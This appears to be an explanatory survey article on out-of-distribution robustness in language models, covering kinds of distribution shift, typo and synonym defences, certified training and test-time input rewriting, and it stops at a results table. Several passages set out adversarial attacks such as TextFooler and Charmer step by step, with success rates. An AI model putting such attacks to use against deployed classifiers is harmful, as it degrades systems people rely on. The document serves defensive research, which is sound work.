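# Defending language models against out-of-distribution text: inference-time adaptation, robust features and distributionally robust training

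## What makes a text input out-of-distribution, and what would count as a defence?

A language model learns statistical patterns from one body of text, and people then use it on other text. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. Text from the same distribution as the training data is in-distribution (ID), and text from a different one is out-of-distribution (OOD). Such differences are common because people misspell words, pick up slang, bring in new subjects, and write differently in a chat window than in a newspaper. Models often do worse on OOD text, and the errors can be serious. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) mentions a translation system that turned "good morning" into "attack them" because of a difference in dialect.

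Much of the research uses text classification, where the model gives each text a label from a fixed list, because right and wrong answers are easy to count. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) note in their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* that robustness is less well defined for open-ended generation, since nobody has a reliable way to score one free-form answer against another.

### Training distribution and test distribution

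Write P for the distribution of the training data and Q for the distribution the model meets in use. Both are distributions over pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y is the right answer. For a model with parameters θ, a loss ℓ measures how far the prediction on x falls from y. Nobody can compute the average loss over the whole of P. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), therefore chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the n examples to hand:

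$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_\theta(x_i, y_i), \qquad (x_i, y_i) \sim P.$$

The standard guarantees for this recipe cover new examples from P, but not from Q. Wang and colleagues define robustness as performance on Q, where Q differs from P. For a classifier f, this is the probability that f(x) = y when (x, y) is drawn from Q.

A good score on held-out data from P is weak evidence about this quantity. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), for example, tested a classifier that separates human from machine writing. When the researchers left one subject domain out of training and tested on it, the classifier performed well below its ID level in all ten rounds.

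The definition still needs some limit on Q. Michel's counterexample is a two-class task in which Q differs from P only in that every label is swapped. Any model that does well on P must then do badly on Q. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, includes only shifts that a method could plausibly overcome. Robustness is always relative to a family of test distributions, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies that family.

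One way to describe such a family is by the part of the joint distribution that moves. Michel lists four cases:

- **Covariate shift:** the texts change, from p(x) to q(x), and the rule p(y | x) that links text to answer stays.
- **Label shift:** the proportions of the answers change, and the texts typical of each answer stay.
- **Concept shift:** the rule itself changes, so the same text now has a different right answer.
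- **Subpopulation shift:** P is a mixture of groups, and Q contains the same groups in other proportions.

### One review in several versions

Suppose a classifier has been trained on ordinary, well-spelt film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The first row of the table is a sentence like those in its training data, and each later row changes one thing.

| What changes | Text | Right answer | Kind of shift |
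|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The film was wonderful and I would happily watch it again. | Positive | None |
| Spelling | The flim was wonderfull and I woud hapily watch it agian. | Positive | Character noise |
| Register | ngl this movie slaps, def watching again | Positive | Background shift |
| Domain | The novel was wonderful and I would happily read it again. | Positive | Background shift |
| Synonyms, picked by an attacker | The film was wondrous and I would gladly watch it anew. | Positive | Adversarial change |
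| A misleading cue | The horror film was wonderful and I would happily watch it again. | Positive | Shortcut failure, if most horror reviews in training were negative |
| Meaning | The film was supposed to be wonderful and I would happily never watch it again. | Negative | Semantic shift |
| The list of answers | The film was wonderful for an hour and unbearable after that. | Mixed, a label absent from training | Semantic shift |

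The distinction between background and semantic shift comes from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021), which divides the features of a text into two parts. Background features φ_b are independent of the label, so that p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b), while semantic features φ_s depend on it. A background shift changes the distribution of φ_b. Between film reviews on IMDB and book reviews on GoodReads, for instance, "movie" is replaced by "book", but "best" and "beautifully" keep their role. A semantic shift changes the distribution of φ_s, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. The paper treats the two sets of features as disjoint for simplicity and classifies mixed cases by the more prominent change.

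The simplification obscures cases such as character noise (swapped, missing, extra or substituted letters), which has been classified as both background shift and semantic shift. Arora and colleagues classify random spelling errors as background shift, because a typo carries no information about the answer. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) classifies character edits as semantic shift, because a misspelt "wonderful" may be a word the model has never seen. Both classifications are accurate, because a typo leaves the meaning clear to a reader but removes the feature the classifier relied on. Categories based on what a text means to people are therefore a poor guide to which texts a model will get wrong.

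The horror review poses a different problem, because every word in it is familiar. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. If horror reviews in the training set are mostly negative, the word "horror" predicts the label under P, and ordinary training will make use of it. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) found that classifiers pick up film genre in this way. It also points out that standard statistical learning offers no way to distinguish a spurious correlation from any other. In causal terms, the cue is spurious because changing a film's genre would not by itself change whether the reviewer's words express approval. Recognising this takes knowledge about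 the world that a single set of labelled reviews may not contain.

Subpopulation shift changes how common different kinds of input are, so no single sentence can illustrate it. Suppose one training review in fifty concerns a documentary, and the classifier is then used on a documentary site. Its training data included the kind of review it now receives, but very few examples of it. Researchers call data that share a source, topic or attribute a group, environment or domain. They often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. One of the WILDS datasets groups online comments by the demographic identities they mention. Arora and colleagues note that a classifier with ordinary training was 34.2% less accurate on its worst group in that dataset than on average.

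Concept shift can happen without any change in the input text. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that people adopt as slang for something good. "The film was sick" might have a negative label in the training set but be praise a few years later.

### Why shift in text is hard to measure

An image is a grid of numbers, so a researcher can add noise of a chosen size, too faint for the eye to see, and assume that the right answer has not changed. Researchers cannot adjust text in the same way. Wang and colleagues observe that text is discrete and that a changed word is almost always visible. Two bodies of text may not even share a vocabulary. More generally, Michel notes that there is no canonical distance between sentences, so there is no straightforward distance between two samples of sentences, let alone two distributions.

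Counting edits does not help much, because a small edit can reverse the answer. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to flip the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Some workers recast a fact as a hope ("is supposed to be fantastic"), and others just changed the star rating. A bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of neural network, scored 79.3% on the original reviews and 55.7% on the revised ones. BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, lost less accuracy. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, collected similar revisions for ten datasets. Their formal definition requires texts to be within some distance ε of the original, but in practice they leave the distance function to experts' judgement.

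The opposite error is to assume that swapping in synonyms preserves the meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) describes TextFooler, an attack that first deletes each word in turn to find those that most influence the prediction. Starting with the most influential, it then tries close synonyms with the same part of speech, keeps those that leave the sentence above a similarity threshold, and stops when the prediction flips. On one set of film reviews, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six.

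The fall in accuracy is real, but how much of it counts as error depends on whether the altered sentences still deserve their old labels, which no formula can determine. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, had people judge the individual substitutions from four attacks of this type and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. Jin and colleagues' own raters found meaning better preserved, though they judged whole sentences.

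Comparing whole collections of text is harder still. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) write in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that earlier evaluations mostly assumed a shift without measuring it. They took English messages that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024 and split them by month, type of user and place. They then compared pairs of sets, each with 1,000 prompts, using MAUVE, a score based on numerical representations of the texts, where values near 0 mean a large shift. The average was 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different places.

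Seegmiller and Preum then fine-tuned two copies of the same base model, one on prompts from the target setting and one on prompts from elsewhere, and had GPT-4o judge which copy answered the target prompts better. Across 192 settings, the mismatched copy lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between user groups. These comparisons don't measure the loss in accuracy or how bad the losing answers were, but they show that ordinary changes in who writes the prompts affect how well models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer.

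It is hard to say what text would be out-of-distribution for a model trained on much of the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model trained only on clean, machine-written stories, so typos are new to it.

### Answering, detecting and resisting attack

Defending a model against OOD text can mean getting it to answer correctly despite the shift, to notice the shift and decline to answer, or to withstand deliberate attempts to break it. A method can achieve one of these goals without helping with the others.

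Arora and colleagues compared two signs that a text is OOD: low confidence in the classifier's own prediction, and high perplexity, which means that a separate language model assigns the text low probability. They scored each by how reliably it ranked OOD texts as more suspicious than ID ones, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. With short film reviews as training data and Yelp business reviews as the test, perplexity scored 98.7 and confidence 57.5. Yet the classifier was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews, against 93.8% of the film reviews, so a system that refused every text flagged by the perplexity detector would have rejected thousands that the classifier labelled correctly.

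Shortcuts produce the reverse problem. One test set contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but do not have the logical relation that such overlap usually signals. Confidence scored 55.0 on this set, close to guessing, because the overlap made the classifier confident in wrong answers.

*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allows a model to meet the OOD standard either by answering correctly or by declining to answer. Declining may well be the better outcome in medicine, but it is different from answering correctly, and a system could meet the standard by declining very often.

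Under natural shift, a defence is judged by its accuracy over Q, or over the worst group in Q. Deliberate attack changes that standard, because an attacker needs only one edit that works and can search for it. TextFooler sent BERT an average of 166 queries for each short film review in its search.

Input rewriting, adaptation during use and robust training are mainly meant to produce correct answers. A method counts as a defence in this sense if it raises accuracy on Q above what ordinary training achieves while the model still answers every input. Any accuracy lost on P should be reported alongside that gain.

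### Where a defence can act

Before deployment, a developer has labelled data but usually hasn't seen inputs from Q, which arrive without labels during use. Most differences between defences follow from this.

Changing the training data is the most direct intervention. A developer can add misspelt copies of the training texts, or revised reviews like those of Kaushik and colleagues. After training on their original and revised reviews combined, the LSTM scored 81.7% on original reviews and 92.0% on revised ones. The developer has to guess the shift in advance, obtain correct labels for the new texts and retrain. Kaushik and colleagues' editors took about five minutes per review, and the whole collection, including sentence pairs for a second task, cost $10,778.

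A second option keeps the data and changes the training objective. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average loss under P with the loss under the worst distribution in a chosen collection, the uncertainty set. Other objectives train the model to use features whose relation to the label holds across several environments. Many of these methods need a group label on every training example, and all of them need access to training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes settings by the data available to the developer. In domain generalisation, the developer has labelled data from several domains and nothing from the test domain. In domain adaptation, the developer also has unlabelled test inputs. Domain generalisation therefore requires the developer to assume that something stays constant across domains and to choose the training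 settings without validation data from Q.

A defence can also change the input instead of the model. Test-time augmentation averages a frozen model's predictions on several rewritten versions of a text. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of this for cases where the weights are frozen, retraining costs too much, or the model is available only through a company's interface. It requires only the ability to query the model and a way to produce good rewrites, so it works without OOD labels or access to the weights.

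Test-time adaptation changes the model's weights or stored state during use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) lists its requirements as a trained model and unlabelled test inputs, which may come as one small batch, a stream or a complete dataset. The method doesn't need access to the original training data, which is an advantage when that data consists of medical records. Without labels, it needs a substitute for the usual loss. A common choice is entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are, and so how unsure the model is. Minimising entropy makes the model more certain, which helps only to the extent that its best guesses were already right.

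## Why do most defences handle only one kind of shift?

Most published defences for language models target one kind of change in the text. Misspelling helps show why, because researchers have tried several quite different defences against it, and each depends on an assumption about what a typo looks like.

### Four defences against typos

The most direct approach is to correct the spelling before the text reaches the classifier. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a word-recognition model in front of a sentiment classifier. They trained the recogniser to recover the original words of film reviews that they had corrupted with swapped, dropped, added and mistyped letters. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and counts of the letters in between, ignoring their order, so "film" and "flim" get the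 same representation. It also uses the rest of the sentence, which helps when a letter is missing or extra.

Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling words outside the recogniser's 10,000-word vocabulary: leaving them unchanged, passing them to another recogniser with a 78,000-word vocabulary, and replacing them with a neutral word such as "a". The larger vocabulary gave fewer word errors than the neutral word (6.9% against 10.6%), but the neutral word gave better protection, because an attacker who can choose among dozens of misspellings gains little if most of them become "a". Without a defence, one well-chosen edit per review cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. With the neutral-word recogniser, accuracy was 75.0% under attack and 88.3% on clean reviews. Clean accuracy fell more in paraphrase detection, from 89% to 84%, because the recogniser altered some correctly spelt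 names.

This defence assumes that typos change only the interior letters of a word and never occur in words of fewer than four letters. The assumption comes from studies of reading, which found that people can understand words with jumbled interior letters if the first and last letters stay in place.

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, make no attempt to recover the intended word. They sort words into groups and give each group a single code, which the classifier receives in place of the word. "At" and "aunt" can both turn into "aut", for example, so putting them in one group means that this typo no longer matters. Taken to the extreme, the idea would put every word in the same group, and the classifier could not tell any two texts of the same length apart. The method therefore looks for a grouping C that scores well on a weighted sum of two quantities, stability and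 fidelity:

$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C),$$

$$\mathrm{Stab}(C) = -\sum_{w} \rho(w)\,|B(w)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}(C) = -\sum_{w} \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w - \mu_{c(w)} \rVert^2 .$$

Here ρ(w) is the frequency of word w, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that typos of w can lead to. The vector v_w represents w, and μ_c(w) is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in its group. Stability is high when typos of common words lead to few codes, and fidelity is high when common words do not have to share a code with other words.

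An advantage of this scheme is that a computer can check its robustness exhaustively. "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 misspellings with at most one edit inside each word, but these usually map to only a few distinct encodings, which can all be tested. Across six classification tasks, BERT with these encodings classified 71.3% of the texts correctly under every permitted misspelling. A much less thorough search for damaging typos reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy to 6.6% and that of BERT with a word recogniser to 35.3%. However, the encodings lowered accuracy on clean text from 86.2% to 76.1%, a large loss for anyone whose users mostly spell correctly.

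A third approach adds misspelt examples to the training data. It needs no extra component, but it assumes that typos in use will resemble those in training. Pruthi and colleagues found that it hardly helped against deliberate attacks. BERT scored 45.8% with no defence, 41.0% after training on random typos and 47.0% after training on edits that had fooled it. The training did not carry over to attacks on new words.

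The remaining option is to change the units that the model reads. Most language models read tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and a typo can break a familiar token into unusual pieces. A character-level model reads individual letters, and a byte-level model reads the numbers that a computer uses to store them. Both rely on the letters that remain correct in a misspelt word. However, in tests by Pruthi and colleagues, one adversarial edit reduced a word-level classifier's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6% and a character-level classifier's from 70.3% to 32.6%. The word-level model treats nearly all misspellings as the same unknown word, whereas every edit gives the character-level model a different input, so the attacker has more options. The same reasoning should apply to byte-level models, though Pruthi and colleagues did not test any.

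### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested whether robustness to one kind of typo extends to others. They trained copies of a character-based translator on text with different kinds of noise and tested each copy on every kind. Keyboard noise replaces one letter per word with a neighbouring key, and scrambling puts all the letters of a word in random order. The natural errors came from records of real corrections, such as Wikipedia edits. The table shows French-to-English results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

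| Training text | Clean test | Swapped letters | Scrambled words | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Scrambled words | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Scrambled and keyboard | 39.23 | 38.85 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
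| All three | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on keyboard typos almost solved the problem of keyboard typos but made little difference on swapped letters, where the model scored 10.56, practically the same as a model trained without typos. Training on scrambled words helped with swapped letters, which are a mild form of scrambling, but made the model worse on keyboard typos, where its score fell from 8.26 to 3.11.

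Training on a mixture of all three kinds of noise produced a model that could handle all three, but lowered the score on clean text by about 5.6 points. When the mixture left out natural errors, the model scored 18.71 on them, barely higher than the model trained on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural errors in German to find out why. Around a third reflected how words sound and another third were missing letters, and their artificial noise contained neither.

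The noise in these tests was extreme. Keyboard typos and scrambling affected every word, and natural errors replaced about 40% of the French words. The translators were also small by today's standards. We can therefore infer little from the scores about how a current system would cope with an ordinary email. They are still good evidence about transfer, because the rows for the trained models differ only in the noise added to the training text.

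A more realistic mixture of errors can do better. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) trained on text with deleted, inserted, substituted and swapped characters, and recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to natural errors. Including deletions probably helped, because many real errors are missing letters. But the same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a translation test built from Reddit posts, which differ from edited text in much more than spelling.

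Building the robustness into the model's design has the same limitation. Belinkov and Bisk also tried representing each word by the average of its letters, so that letter order could not matter. This translator scored 34.26 on French text whether or not the words were scrambled, but 4.27 on text with keyboard typos. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025), a survey, describes a similar case in PIXEL, a language model that processes text as an image. PIXEL handles the replacement of a character with a similar-looking one well, and this kind of change hardly alters the image.

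### When typos break the rules

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens to typo defences when an attacker ignores their assumptions. Its attack, Charmer, tests every position in a text to find the 20 where a change does the most damage. It then tries all the available characters in those positions, keeps the most damaging edit and repeats the process until the prediction flips or it has made ten edits.

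The researchers removed five limits that earlier tests had placed on attackers, one at a time. The table shows the attack success rate on short film reviews, which is the percentage of correctly classified reviews that the attack made the model misclassify.

| What the attacker may do | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Obey all five limits | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| Also edit words of under four letters | 74.61 | 0.96 |
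| Also edit the same word twice | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| Also change last letters | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| Also change first letters | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Also use characters other than lowercase English letters | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| Ignore all five limits | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The word recogniser failed even with every limit on the attack in place, probably because Charmer could make up to ten edits where Pruthi and colleagues had allowed one or two. The robust encodings stopped almost every attack that used the typos they were built for, but relaxing just the limit on which characters the attacker could use raised the attack's success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%. The original guarantee was correct, but it covered a narrower set of typos than people make, since anyone typing quickly will sometimes get a first letter wrong or hit a punctuation key.

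These are worst-case figures, and accidental typos do much less harm than ones an attacker has searched for. But the same study also found that protection did not transfer between character-level and word-level attacks. Training BERT on Charmer's edits cut the success of character-level attacks from 64.0% to 20.3%, while the success of word-substitution attacks stayed at 95.2%. Training on word substitutions cut the success of word-substitution attacks to 71.4%, but it gave no protection against character edits, and accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.4% to 80.9%.

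### Synonyms and dialect

Certified training is a comparable defence against synonym swaps. The developer lists the permitted substitutes for each word, and the training procedure calculates a bound on how far any combination of them could move the model's prediction, then adjusts the model to keep that bound small. If the bound is small enough, no combination of listed synonyms can change the answer. Jones and colleagues point out that the bounds become looser as networks get deeper, so much so that they are useless for BERT, and that every task needs its own computationally demanding training.

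The guarantee also covers only what is on the list. If a model is certified to treat "wonderful" and "wondrous" alike, that guarantee doesn't extend to "wonderfull" or to book reviews. Certified training against typos is limited in the same way. Jones and colleagues discuss one version that covers up to three substituted characters but no insertions or deletions.

A common way to handle dialect and slang is normalisation, in which software rewrites non-standard words in a standard form before the model processes them. This assumes that a standard form exists and that the conversion loses nothing of value. Sperduti and Moreo note that "labor" and "labour" have no single standard form. They add that in literary translation, a character's dialect may need a matching dialect in the other language, and normalisation would erase the original dialect. The method also doesn't carry over to other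 shifts, because rules for one dialect don't contain the vocabulary of another, and the unfamiliar words in a new subject area are already in standard form.

Even typo defences may not carry over between writing systems. People usually type Japanese phonetically and let software convert the result into characters, so a slip can produce a valid but wrong character. Noise based on an English keyboard doesn't include such errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) observes that most typo research focuses on English, with little attention to errors of this kind.

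### Why the defences stay narrow

There are formal limits on what a general method could achieve, but much of the narrowness has practical causes. The first is that typos are very easy to produce. A few lines of code can misspell any dataset, whereas natural misspellings are rare in most text and slow to collect. Sperduti and Moreo know of only one public dataset of natural misspellings gathered for research, MTNT. They give the usual measure of damage as

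$$e\big(m, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) - e\big(m, \{(\tilde{x}_i, y_i)\}\big),$$

where e is the score of model m, and x̃ᵢ is a misspelt copy of the text xᵢ. The same right answer yᵢ appears on both sides, so nobody has to label anything again, and the measure works for any task that already has labelled data.

This works only if the change doesn't affect the right answer. Typos usually don't affect it. When Pruthi and colleagues showed people 50 reviews that their attack had altered, 48 still expressed the original sentiment. Synonym swaps are less likely to preserve the right answer. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model that marks students' answers and found that synonym swaps harmed its reliability more than typos did. Some of the swaps had changed the meaning of the student's answer or broken its grammar, so the lower mark may have been deserved.

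There is no comparable generator for a new domain or register. For example, no simple edit turns a film review into a realistic book review with a known label. Someone has to find or write the new texts and check their labels, as Kaushik and colleagues' editors did. A language model can rewrite a review in slang, but the slang will come from that model's training data and may not match what users write. Someone also still has to check that the original label applies.

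Another reason is that a defence works by ignoring some features of the text, and which features it can safely ignore depends on the shift and the task. Spelling is mostly irrelevant to whether a review is positive, although a stretched word such as "goooood" adds emphasis. But spelling can help identify an unknown author. Sperduti and Moreo give the example of someone who types "allñow" for "allow", which suggests a Spanish keyboard, and a typo corrector would remove that evidence.

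The way researchers evaluate defences does little to correct this narrowness. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) finds that defences often address a specific vulnerability and are hard to generalise, and that the field has no unified benchmark. A defence against typos can look successful on a typo test without anyone testing it on other kinds of input.

### How much typos still hurt

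Typos remain a problem for recent models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one letter in 10% of the words in questions from four reasoning benchmarks. Keyboard typos reduced the average accuracy of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with its extended reasoning mode on. These averages rest on 100 questions per benchmark, so small differences between models mean little, but a doubling of the error rate is harder to attribute to chance.

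Among the open models in the study, accuracy fell most on multi-step arithmetic. On a set of school maths problems, keyboard typos reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5% to 70.6%, and swapped letters reduced it to 56.9%. Adding fillers such as "um" made almost no difference. Most of the arithmetic failures involved damaged numbers. This complicates the result, since a human reader may not be able to recover a mistyped number either.

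*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided that difficulty by leaving numbers intact. The study generated typos from the keyboard layouts of 12 languages and tested 18 open models. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models' scores fell from just over 50% to about 45% on a multiple-choice test, but barely changed on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Models also scored better with these realistic typos than with random edits, so tests that use random edits probably overstate the harm from real typos.

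The evidence that larger models are more robust is mixed. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, Gemma models lost 9.9%, 5.7% and 3.7% of their scores, from smallest to largest. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that heavy typos changed 16.0% of answers from a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% from one with 9 billion. However, *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relationship between size and robustness to typos. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in the letters within Korean syllables still hurt Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters.

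### When a narrow defence is enough

A developer who knows what the shift will be may not need a more general defence. Someone digitising an archive, for instance, can build a defence from a sample of the scanner's mistakes. Narrow defences can also be easy to reuse. The word recogniser learns from unlabelled text and can be placed in front of any classifier. With it, BERT's accuracy is 88.3% when the only threat is a single pair of swapped letters, two points below its accuracy on clean text. Jones and colleagues built their encodings once and used them for all six tasks.

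An ordinary spell-checker can improve the translation of misspelt text, but it doesn't help in every language. Belinkov and Bisk ran naturally misspelt text through Google's spell-checker before giving it to Google Translate. The BLEU score rose from 16.7 to 21.4 for French and from 18.6 to 25.0 for German, though both remained far below the scores for clean text. For Czech, it fell from 12.3 to 11.2. The checker often suggested many possible word forms in Czech, and Belinkov and Bisk always used the first.

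Results with newer models are less encouraging. Zhu and colleagues found that neither spell-checking the question nor asking a model to repair it before answering consistently recovered the lost accuracy. A perfect correction would restore the original score, so the remaining loss must come from typos that the tools missed or corrected wrongly. More capable correctors may reduce this loss, including those that repair words changed by an attacker using a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words.

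A developer who expects several kinds of noise can combine defences, as Belinkov and Bisk did by training on a mixture of noise. This worked for every kind of noise in the mixture, but they still had to know which kinds to include.

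## Can unfamiliar input be rewritten before the model reads it?

A word recogniser like the one Pruthi and colleagues built can repair only spelling, but a language model can rewrite whole sentences. A single rewriter in front of a frozen classifier could therefore, in principle, deal with typos, slang and an unfamiliar subject. Some methods repair the text once and classify the result, while others average the classifier's predictions over several rewrites.

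### Undoing an attacker's synonyms

When an attacker swaps in synonyms, some of the new words fit their context badly, and a masked language model can help find them. *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (McDermott, Yang and Mao, 2023) builds a defence on this idea. Its method, Mask-Defense, adapts the input text rather than the model.

Mask-Defense hides each word in turn and measures the masked language model's loss on it, which is high when the model gives the hidden word a low probability. It then goes through the words from the highest loss down. For each one, it considers the 50 words that the model finds most likely in that position. Likelihood alone would be a poor guide, because "good" and "bad" fit equally well in "Today was a ___ day". The method therefore also compares the old word w with each candidate w′, using word vectors designed to capture synonymy. It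 accepts the first candidate whose similarity C satisfies

$$C(w, w') \ge \mu + 2\sigma,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of similarity over all pairs of words. It stops after three replacements.

One test text was a news story about Ireland's football manager. TextFooler changed "manager" to "governance" and a 3-0 "win" to a 3-0 "getting", among other edits, and BERT's label changed from Sports to World. Mask-Defense put back "manager" and replaced "getting" with "victory", which was enough to restore the correct label even though several of TextFooler's other words remained.

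McDermott and colleagues collected 1,000 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset. Mask-Defense reversed 79.0% of the TextFooler attacks on news stories and 75.6% of those on Yelp reviews. Against PWWS, an older word-substitution attack, the figures were 68.8% and 65.7%. At least 98% of the unattacked texts that BERT had classified correctly kept their correct label.

Mask-Defense failed more often on heavily altered texts. An attacker can check the classifier's output and keep changing words until the label flips, whereas Mask-Defense makes at most three changes, without using the classifier. It therefore works best when the altered text is only just past the point where the label changes. On news stories altered by TextFooler, the classifier's average loss was 1.28 (a probability of roughly 28% for the right label) for the texts that Mask-Defense repaired and 2.24 (roughly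 11%) for those it did not.

The attacks in this test targeted the undefended classifier, so the test didn't measure how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it. Similar defences for images have done badly against such attackers. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) designed attacks specifically for nine of them, including a forerunner of Mask-Defense. With that forerunner, the model's accuracy under attack was 58.4%, compared with 59.4% without it.

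A developer can also train a model to do the rewriting. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) attacked a training set with TextFooler and saved every intermediate version of each text along with the final one. They trained T5, a model that turns one text into another, to recover the original from any of these versions and to leave unaltered texts as they were. On short film reviews, the rewriter lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean text by 0.5%. It also improved a news classifier's accuracy under attack by more than 10%, although it had seen only film reviews in training. It transfers better than most typo defences, but Gupta and colleagues tested transfer only between tasks and attacks, not to natural shifts such as a new register.

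### Averaging over several rewrites

A single rewrite can go wrong, and the classifier then has nothing else to go on. Test-time augmentation reduces this risk by keeping the original text and combining its prediction with those for several rewrites. It has three steps:

1. **Rewrite:** produce m − 1 new versions of the text x, so that with the original there are m versions x₁, …, x_m.
2. **Predict:** run the frozen classifier on each version to get a probability for every label.
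3. **Average:** take the mean probability of each label and choose the label with the highest mean.

$$\bar{p}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(y \mid x_i), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_y \bar{p}(y).$$

Suppose a classifier trained only on standard English reads the slangy review "ngl this movie slaps, def watching again" and gives the wrong label, negative, a probability of 0.55. For two rewrites of the review in plainer English, the probability of the negative label is 0.30 and 0.25. The mean over all three versions is (0.55 + 0.30 + 0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.37, so the prediction changes to positive.

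Some systems count votes instead, because a model that answers in words may not provide probabilities. Voting and averaging can give different results. If the classifier had given the original a probability of 0.95 for negative, the mean would have been 0.50, a tie, but the vote would still have been two to one for positive. Averaging gives more weight to confident predictions, which helps only if those predictions are more accurate.

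### Paraphrasing and in-context rewriting

Good rewrites are hard to produce because they must differ enough from the original to change the classifier's prediction but still mean the same thing. O'Brien and colleagues used Stable Beluga 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and compared two prompts. The first is an instruction to paraphrase the input. The second, which they call in-context rewriting, contains 16 texts from the classifier's training data and an instruction to rewrite the input as if it were one of them, changing details if necessary. Each test used the original and four rewrites.

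The tests covered three tasks. For sentiment, the classifiers were trained on Amazon reviews and tested on SST-5 (film reviews), SemEval (tweets) and DynaSent. For toxicity, they were trained on comments from news sites and tested on AdvCivil, ToxiGen and Implicit Hate. The sentiment and toxicity data come from BOSS, a benchmark that pairs training data with dissimilar test data. For news topics, GPT-3.5 rewrote the test stories as social media posts, which changed the style and was meant to preserve the topic.

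The table shows BERT's average accuracy on the OOD sets for each task.

| How the extra versions were made | Sentiment | Toxicity | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra versions | 52.05 | 53.88 | 88.57 |
| Inserting words | 51.66 | 53.11 | 88.86 |
| Substituting words | 51.44 | 52.70 | 88.77 |
| Translating into German and back | 52.41 | 62.11 | 88.53 |
| Paraphrasing | 55.24 | 64.67 | 88.97 |
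| In-context rewriting | 57.17 | 61.06 | 89.72 |

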